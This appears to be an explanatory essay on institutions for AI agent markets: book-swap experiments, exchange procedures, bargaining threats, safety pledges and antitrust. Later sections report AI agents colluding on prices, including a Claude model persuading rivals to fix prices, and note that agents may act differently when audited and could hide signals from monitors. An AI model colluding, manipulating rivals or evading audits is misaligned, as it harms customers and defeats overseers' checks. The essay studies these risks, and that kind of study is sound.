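Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026) was a more controlled sequel to Project Deal. Employees in six offices each brought in a book to give away, talked with Claude for about five minutes about what they liked to read, and then sent an agent to pitch, haggle and make deals on an open trading floor. The aim was for everyone to go home with a book they would enjoy.

The participants also ranked ten books, and Anthropic compared these rankings with the ones their agents had inferred. The agents agreed with their users about which of two books was better in 61 percent of pairs. Anthropic considers this surprisingly good for such a short chat, but it is only about 11 percentage points better than guessing.

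Anthropic found that the agents traded well, and that the market fell short mainly because the agents knew too little about the people they represented. Suppose two people each own a book, and each agent, however well it haggles, has a 61 percent chance of correctly judging which of the two books its person prefers. If both people would prefer the other's book, the agents will swap them only when both judge correctly, which happens about 37 percent of the time (0.61 × 0.61). If both would rather keep their own, the agents will still swap the books when both are wrong, about 15 percent of the time (0.39 × 0.39).

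This differs from the information problem that Myerson and Satterthwaite studied, in which traders know their own values and gain by hiding them. The readers in Project Swap had every reason to tell their agents the truth, but five minutes wasn't long enough to tell them enough. An agent in Project Deal also lacked information. It judged its user's taste correctly but bought him exactly the same snowboard he already owned.

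Agents could learn more about their users' tastes by reading the users' messages or purchase records. But they may also learn the highest price a user would pay, which another agent could try to trick them into revealing.

Anthropic then reran every trading floor dozens of times with different models and instructions. The choice of model again affected negotiating outcomes more than the instructions did. With so many reruns, this result is less likely to be due to chance than those from Project Deal's four markets. But the participants still all worked for one company and were giving away books, and every agent in the original market was a Claude model. The results may not hold when agents from different developers negotiate, since they could apply different standards of fairness.

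### Who gets which book?

Even perfectly informed agents can miss good trades if they only look for deals between two people. Suppose A wants B's book, B wants C's, and C wants A's, and each likes their own book second best. No two of them would both gain from a swap, but a three-way trade would give each of them their favourite.

An institution can find such exchanges. In 1974, Lloyd Shapley and Herbert Scarf published a procedure for doing so, which they credited to David Gale. Everyone reports a ranking of the books and points to the owner of their favourite. At least one loop must form, though it may be one person pointing to themselves. Everyone in a loop takes their favourite book and leaves. The others then point to the owners of their favourites among the remaining books, and the process repeats until no one is left.

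If nobody is indifferent between two books, the result is on the Pareto frontier and leaves nobody with a book they like less than the one they started with. Nobody can get a better book by lying about their ranking. This doesn't contradict the Myerson-Satterthwaite theorem, because no money changes hands and efficiency here means only that no further exchange would help everyone involved. The procedure needs accurate rankings, so the errors of the agents in Project Swap would have affected its results too.

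Aldridge (2026), in *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI*, argues that agent commerce lacks rules of this kind. She calls allocation the missing layer in the technical standards that agents use to trade. These standards let agents communicate and pay, but do not determine who should get a scarce item that several of them want.

Her survey also traces how the main obstacle to good market design has changed. It was first the rationality of human traders, then speed, then control over the order of transactions, and it is now how much detail participants can report about what they want. She writes, "Impossibility results persist; only their cost moves." The results of Project Swap fit her account of these obstacles well.

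### What an open market would need

In Project Deal, Anthropic supplied most of what the market needed. It knew who the participants were, Slack recorded every offer, and Anthropic settled the balances with gift cards. Buyers met sellers in person, and anyone who cheated would have had to face a colleague at work.

Strangers need other systems to do these jobs. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025), by Alan Chan and colleagues, calls for systems that attribute actions to particular agents and the people responsible for them, shape how agents interact, and detect and repair harm. It compares these systems to HTTPS, the protocol that secures connections to websites. For example, an agent in Denver might agree to buy a used bicycle for $70 from an agent in Chicago.

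The buyer has to know that the seller's agent acts for a real person, and that this person can't escape a bad reputation by opening a new account. In October 2025, Visa introduced a protocol that helps online shops tell approved shopping agents from other bots. Checking an agent that visits a shop is easier than checking two private individuals who have never traded before.

**Records.** If the buyer later denies having wanted a bicycle, the seller needs proof. Under the Agent Payments Protocol, which Google announced in September 2025, users sign digital "mandates" specifying what an agent may buy and on what terms. A mandate can show that the user authorised the purchase, but not that the agent chose well within those terms.

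**Escrow.** A third party can hold the $70 until the bicycle arrives. This removes the risk that the seller takes the money and sends nothing. Software can release the money instantly, but it can't inspect the frame if the buyer claims that it's cracked. The escrow service then has to decide whom to believe.

**Dispute resolution.** A platform can settle a dispute between two agents if both use it. In *Who governs the swarm?*, Baronchelli (2026) expects a few platforms to govern their own agents tightly, with nobody able to settle disputes between them. He would prefer something more like existing markets, in which different institutions hold different powers. A person harmed by a decision that many agents produced together would also need someone with the authority to put it right.

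**Liability.** Some of the legal framework for agents that trade for people already exists, although Anthropic wrote in its report on Project Deal that it doesn't yet. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law that nearly every American state has adopted, allows electronic agents to form a contract even if no person reviewed the terms. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada responsible for wrong information that its chatbot had given a passenger about fares. The law is much less clear about whether the user, the agent's developer, the platform or the seller should pay if a hidden instruction tricks the buyer's agent into offering too much.

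In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) classify agent markets by whether people designed them or they arose spontaneously, and by how easily their effects spread to the rest of the economy. They think the current course leads to a vast, unplanned agent economy with few barriers between it and the rest of the economy. This could allow a great deal of coordination, but could also spread financial shocks and increase inequality. Anthropic's markets were safer on both counts because the company designed them and limited what each agent could spend.

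Developers still have to decide how hard an agent should push for its user. According to *Les agents IA négocient à votre place* (Loupia, 2026), Anthropic has been asking law firms how they defend a client without crushing the other side. American lawyers may not lie about material facts, so an agent under the same rule couldn't describe a bicycle with a cracked frame as undamaged. But lawyers' rules generally don't treat a statement about the lowest offer a client would accept as a statement of material fact, so the agent could still claim that its user needs at least $75 for a bicycle they would sell for $60.

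## Who gains, who pays, and where do the institutions come from?

Two radio stations that broadcast on the same frequency drown each other out, so governments all gain from rules that assign them separate frequencies. But governments can disagree about which rules to adopt. Rich countries preferred "first come, first served" because they already had stations. Many poorer countries wanted to reserve frequencies for stations they could not yet afford to build. Either rule was better for everyone than constant interference.

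### Choosing the rules

In *Global Communications and National Power* (1991), Stephen Krasner argued that in global communications, states mostly disagreed about which point on the frontier to choose, and that their relative power explained the result. Other scholars had mostly treated international institutions as remedies for market failures that kept states inside the frontier.

Power also affected whether states agreed on any rules. Any state with a transmitter can interfere with its neighbours' broadcasts, so even the strongest states needed the others' cooperation. States created shared rules for the radio spectrum, and those rules changed as the balance of power changed. By contrast, a state with satellites could photograph other countries without their help. Some of those countries wanted a right to refuse this, but the states with satellites had little reason to grant it, and no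 common rules emerged.

The political scientist Jack Knight argues more generally in *Institutions and Social Conflict* (1992) that institutions are by-products of conflict over who gets what. In the chapter *The Spontaneous Emergence of Social Institutions*, he reasons that if rules affect how people share the benefits of social life, people will try to get the rules that give them the largest share. The group may benefit from the result even if nobody chose the rule for that reason.

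In *How the Battle of the Sexes sheds light on the battle*, Farrell (2024) explains Knight's argument with a small game. Two people each prefer a different rule. Whichever rule they adopt, the person who prefers it gets 2 and the other gets 1. Nothing in the game favours either rule, and both people get 0 if they can't agree.

Now suppose A would get 0.9 without an agreement, while B would still get 0. A gives up only 0.1 by refusing B's rule, but B gives up 1 by refusing A's. Both know this, so B is more likely to back down. If many people in A's position meet many people in B's position, everyone comes to expect the same result, and the expectation becomes an informal rule. Farrell applies this to norms that restrict women. Women who disagreed with men often had worse alternatives and sometimes faced violence.

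One reply is that even an unequal rule can leave everyone better off than no rule. It does in the game, where B gets 1 instead of 0, and so did many of the unequal contracts in CT-Bench. In Project Deal, a seller with a weaker agent could still gain from the sale.

But the reply takes the disagreement point as given. If B would get 0 only because A would punish a refusal, the rule makes B better off only compared with what A threatened to do. The reply also assumes that B can refuse. Moe objects in *Power and Political Institutions* that many political institutions benefit some people at the expense of others, because anyone with enough power can impose them. A minority that has to obey a law can end up worse off than without it.

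Powerful people may also keep a rule that wastes some of the gains. Suppose one rule gives A 6 and B 1, and another gives A 4 and B 5. If B paid A 2.5 under the second rule, they would get 6.5 and 2.5, which is better for both. But if the second rule also gives B the power to stop paying, A has no reason to accept it. Daron Acemoglu (2003) argued that commitment problems like this are why there is no political version of the Coase theorem. People who hold power can't make a binding promise not to use it later, because no court can enforce the promise against them.

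### Threats and better alternatives

This is also why parties try to change the disagreement point before they bargain. Suppose A and B can share $100 if they agree, and they follow the Nash solution.

| | A's payoff without a deal | B's payoff without a deal | A's share of the $100 | B's share of the $100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neither has an alternative | 0 | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| A has an alternative worth $40 | 40 | 0 | 70 | 30 |
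| A will destroy $40 of B's property if they don't agree | 0 | −40 | 70 | 30 |
| The same threat costs A $10 to carry out | −10 | −40 | 65 | 35 |

A's alternative raises A's share by $20 even though A never uses it. A would therefore pay up to $20 to have it. If it costs $10, A ends up with $60 and B with $30, so $10 was wasted before they started bargaining. B has the same incentive to invest in an alternative.

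A gains as much from lowering B's disagreement payoff as from raising its own by the same amount, because the division depends on the difference between the two. Normally B could ignore the threat in the last row, since A would lose $10 by carrying it out and gain nothing. But a commitment device removes this protection. If A can bind a program to release a payment when goods arrive, A may also be able to bind it to do damage if B refuses to pay.

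A player can even extort a partner in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In 2012, William Press and Freeman Dyson showed that in an indefinitely repeated game, one player can choose a strategy that fixes the relation between the two players' average payoffs. In the running game, A could ensure that A's gain over mutual defection is always three times B's. B then does best by cooperating in every round, which gives A about 2.29 and B about 1.43, more than either would get if both always defected.

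People don't always accept such terms. In 2014, Christian Hilbe, Torsten Röhl and Manfred Milinski had people play against programs that followed extortionate or generous strategies. Many people refused to cooperate fully with the extortionate programs, even though refusing reduced their own earnings. As a result, the generous programs earned more than the extortionate ones.

B could also commit in advance to never giving in, but if A has already committed to the threat, they both lose. Courts deal with the problem by choosing which promises to enforce. They enforce a promise to pay for a bicycle but not one to burn down a house. A program that carries out whatever its owner has written would enforce both.

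Bargaining can be hard to distinguish from extortion. In Coase's example, the uphill owner can say, "Pay me $50 for a wall, or my water will flood your land." This is an ordinary offer if the owner has a right to let the water flow; otherwise it is a demand for money to stop doing harm. As with Krier's diesel trucks, someone has to settle the rights before a platform can allow offers and forbid threats.

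### Who builds the institution?

Bates (1988), in *Contra Contractarianism*, asked why self-interested people would create an institution in the first place. A village that can't stop its members from overgrazing a pasture could hire a guard. But villagers benefit from the guard whether or not they pay, so each would rather let the others pay. Creating an institution to solve a free-rider problem is therefore itself a free-rider problem, even if everyone would gain equally from the guard.

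Ostrom makes the same point about designing and enforcing rules for a shared resource in *An institutional approach to the study of self-organization and self-governance*, the second chapter of *Governing the Commons*. She describes two standard solutions, the firm and the state. In each, an owner or ruler organises everyone else and keeps part of the gain, so they have a reason to do the work. This explains where an institution comes from, but the founder also gains power over how people share the benefits.

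Ostrom wanted to explain how groups manage without such a founder. She suggests that shared norms can make this easier, because a group needs less monitoring and punishment when most people are ashamed to break a promise.

### A vote to be bound

*Institution Formation in Public Goods Games* (Kosfeld, Okada and Riedl, 2009) tested whether people would create an institution that others could free-ride on. In each of 20 rounds, each person in a group of four received 20 points. Every point contributed to a common project paid each person in the group 0.4 points in one version and 0.65 in the other. Before contributing, each person said whether they would join an organisation whose members had to contribute all their points. The volunteers then learned how many had volunteered and voted on whether to form the organisation. If they all agreed, it was formed and they shared a cost of 2 points.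 Everyone else could still contribute nothing.

If nobody contributes, each person keeps 20 points. The table shows what they earn with an organisation, assuming that outsiders contribute nothing, and how often people voted to form one.

| | Each member earns | Each outsider earns | How often the volunteers formed it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Return of 0.4, two volunteers | 15 | 36 | 3% |
| Return of 0.4, three volunteers | 23.3 | 44 | 23% |
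| Return of 0.4, four volunteers | 31.5 | – | 69% |
| Return of 0.65, two volunteers | 25 | 46 | 38% |
| Return of 0.65, three volunteers | 38.3 | 59 | 37% |
| Return of 0.65, four volunteers | 51.5 | – | 91% |

If people care only about their own points in a single round, the most stable outcome is the smallest organisation whose members gain by forming it, which has three members when the return is 0.4 and two when it is 0.65. At a return of 0.4, three volunteers gain 3.3 points each by forming one, so the fourth person can stay out and earn 44 points.

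Groups usually voted down organisations that left someone out, even when every member would have gained. In the version with the lower return, 83 percent of the organisations formed included all four people, compared with 68 percent in the version with the higher return. In the last five rounds, groups in which everyone volunteered formed the organisation at least 90 percent of the time.

Kosfeld and colleagues explain the rejections by a dislike of inequality. In their model, a person's satisfaction falls with how far they trail each of the other three people, on average. An outsider to a three-member organisation earns 20.7 points more than a member, so a member who minds each point of this average gap about half as much as losing a point of their own would vote no. This also fits the higher rate of approval with a return of 0.65, where members lose more by rejecting. But the same four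 people stayed together for 20 rounds, so they may have rejected an organisation of three to push the fourth person into joining later, and the votes alone can't separate these motives.

With a return of 0.4, the chance to form an organisation raised average contributions from 5.0 to 10.6 points and efficiency from 25 to 51 percent. With a return of 0.65, contributions rose only from 12.4 to 14.1 points, which was not statistically significant. In that version, people also seemed to contribute less after a failed vote than those who never had the option to form an organisation.

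These results make the founding problem look less hopeless than Bates's argument suggests. However, the experimenters supplied the voting procedure, and in the main experiment they bound members to contribute instead of leaving enforcement to the group. All four members also had the same stakes, so they had no reason to disagree about the terms. Governments negotiating a climate treaty have none of these advantages.

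### Bargains that outsiders pay for

An agreement can help everyone who signs it and hurt people who had no say. Ostrom sets this problem aside by considering only users who can't influence market prices and don't significantly affect anyone outside the resource.

Price fixing is an example of what she left out. Suppose two shops sell a product that costs them $10, and 100 possible customers value it at amounts spread evenly between $10 and $30. If the shops compete until the price falls to $10, they make no profit and the customers gain $1,000 in total. If the shops agree to charge $20, half of the customers buy, each shop earns $250, and the customers' total gain falls to $250.

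The agreement is a Pareto improvement for the shops, but it cuts the combined gain of shops and customers from $1,000 to $750. A cartel is therefore a cooperative institution for its members, and it relies on the same tools as any other, including repeated dealing, monitoring and punishment.

In 2020, Emilio Calvano and colleagues showed that simple pricing programs could learn by trial and error to collude in a simulated market, even though they could not communicate. The programs typically earned 70 to 90 percent of the extra profit that a monopoly would bring. When the researchers forced one program to cut its price, its rival also cut its price, and both then gradually returned to the high price, although nobody had programmed them to punish price cuts. The programs needed hundreds of thousands of rounds of practice in a market that never changed, so critics doubted that real sellers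 would get the same result.

Language models don't need that practice. In a study first released in 2024 and later revised, Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer had GPT-4 agents set prices in a similar market. Within a few hundred rounds, the agents reached prices well above the competitive level without being told to collude. Apparently harmless changes to the wording of their instructions greatly affected how high the prices went.

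Newer agents have also colluded openly. In February 2026, Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, reported on a simulation in which agents ran competing vending machines. Claude Opus 4.6 persuaded its three rivals to fix prices with it. The model had been instructed to do whatever it took to maximise its bank balance. Andon Labs noted signs that it knew it was in a simulation, so it is uncertain whether it would do the same with real customers.

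Real competitors also differ from each other more than simulated ones do. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), Jussi Keppo and colleagues found that similar agents charged 22 percent more than the competitive price. The markup fell to 10 percent when the agents differed in patience and to 7 percent when they had different access to data. Adding competitors also made collusion harder, but pairing a large model with a smaller one didn't, because one followed the other's lead. If most sellers use a few similar models, real markets could be closer to the worrying simulations.

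Some evidence comes from a real market, though it concerns older software. Stephanie Assad and colleagues (2024) studied German petrol stations. They could not observe the pricing algorithms directly, so they inferred from changes in pricing which stations had adopted them. Where only two stations competed, margins rose if both had adopted the software but not if only one had. This is what we would expect if the programs learned to avoid price wars, but it doesn't show how language-model agents would behave.

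### Safety pledges in a race

Outsiders can also be harmed when companies race to develop a technology. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models a race between two AI developers, each of which can take safety precautions or skip them. A developer that skips them moves faster but risks a disaster that wipes out everything it has gained.

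In the main example, a developer that skips precautions moves 1.5 times as fast, and the winner's prize is worth 10,000 after 100 steps. The table shows the average prize money per round and leaves out some much smaller costs and income.

| Risk of disaster | Both safe | Both unsafe | One unsafe, one safe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 50 each | 60 each | 120 and 0 |
| 60% | 50 each | 30 each | 60 and 0 |
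| 90% | 50 each | 7.5 each | 15 and 0 |

Two developers in a race face a prisoner's dilemma when the risk is 60 percent, but when it is 20 percent, both earn more by skipping precautions. A sanction on all unsafe work helps in the prisoner's dilemma, but if it is strong and easy to impose, it also stops risk-taking that would benefit both developers. A regulator could avoid this by sanctioning only the dangerous races, but it may not know the risk until it is too late to act.

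Han and colleagues propose a voluntary safety pledge for developers. The pledge takes effect only if both developers make it, and only a developer that breaks it faces a sanction. When the risk is 60 percent, the developers that do well work safely with anyone who also pledges, skip precautions otherwise, and punish those that break the pledge. Two such developers earn 50 each. If a developer refuses to pledge, its rival skips precautions and both earn only 30. When the risk is 20 percent, developers do better by refusing, which earns them 60.

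In the simulations, voluntary pledges with sanctions produced the best result for the developers at low, medium and high risk, and generally did better than sanctions that applied to everyone. The sanctions were essential. When punishers lost as much as the cheats they punished, some developers pledged and then broke their promise.

The model excludes effects on outsiders. When both developers take a 20 percent risk, together they gain 20 more per round than if they had worked safely, even after losing an average of 30 to disasters. If each disaster also made outsiders lose as much as the lost prize, outsiders would lose an average of 30 per round, which is more than the developers' extra 20. A voluntary pledge would then allow the races that the public would want to stop.

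Developers in the model also learn by copying whoever has earned the most in many earlier races. They can't learn this way about a disaster that has never happened. The result therefore supports making pledges enforceable, but it is weak evidence that a government should let developers decide whether to pledge.

### Protecting the people outside

One response is to include everyone who would be affected. In the example of the two shops, the customers lose $750 when the price rises and the shops gain $500, so the customers could pay the shops to keep the price low and everyone would gain. But the average loss is only $7.50, so few customers would bother to negotiate, and each would rather let the others pay. A consumer group or government agency could represent them, but its staff may have interests of their own. If everyone had a veto, a single holdout could block a useful agreement.

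Antitrust law instead forbids some agreements. American price-fixing law generally applies only when competitors have agreed to fix prices, so two companies whose agents separately learn to keep prices high may have broken no law. The rules are easier to apply when competitors share a pricing service. In 2024, the US Department of Justice sued RealPage, whose software used landlords' private data to recommend rents. Under a settlement proposed in November 2025, the company would have to limit its use of competing landlords' recent non-public data. The limit would not affect separate agents that watch only public prices.

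A strict ban can also prevent agreements that help outsiders. For example, competing AI developers might agree to slow down and take more time over safety, which may reduce competition in the short run.

Regulators could also audit agents before companies use them. In *Institutional AI*, Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues (2026) warn that agents that behave well alone can start to collude through repeated interaction, so an audit of one agent would miss the collusion. An auditor could instead run several agents together and force one to cut its price, as Calvano and colleagues did. If the others retaliate and all of them then return to a high price, they are probably colluding. But the auditor needs access to competitors' agents, which may behave differently during a test. Agents could also hide signals in ordinary messages or in the timing of price changes.

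Pierucci and colleagues therefore want to govern whole populations of agents while they operate. They propose a "governance graph", a formal map of who may do what, what monitors can observe, which actions are penalized and how the system records evidence. They aim to make following the rules each agent's best choice, instead of relying only on training or written instructions.

The same research group tested this idea on language-model agents that chose how much to produce in a simulated market. Severe collusion occurred in 50 percent of runs without governance and in 5.6 percent of runs with a governance graph. Telling the agents not to collude made no reliable difference. But the simulation gave the enforcer the information and power it needed. In a real market, agents could move their business to a platform with weaker rules, unless the platforms cooperated or a government required the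 same rules everywhere.

Someone also has to write the graph and decide which behaviour counts as collusion. A marketplace could do this, because it can see every offer and exclude agents that break the rules. But if it earns a percentage of each sale, it may make more money when sellers keep prices somewhat above the competitive level.
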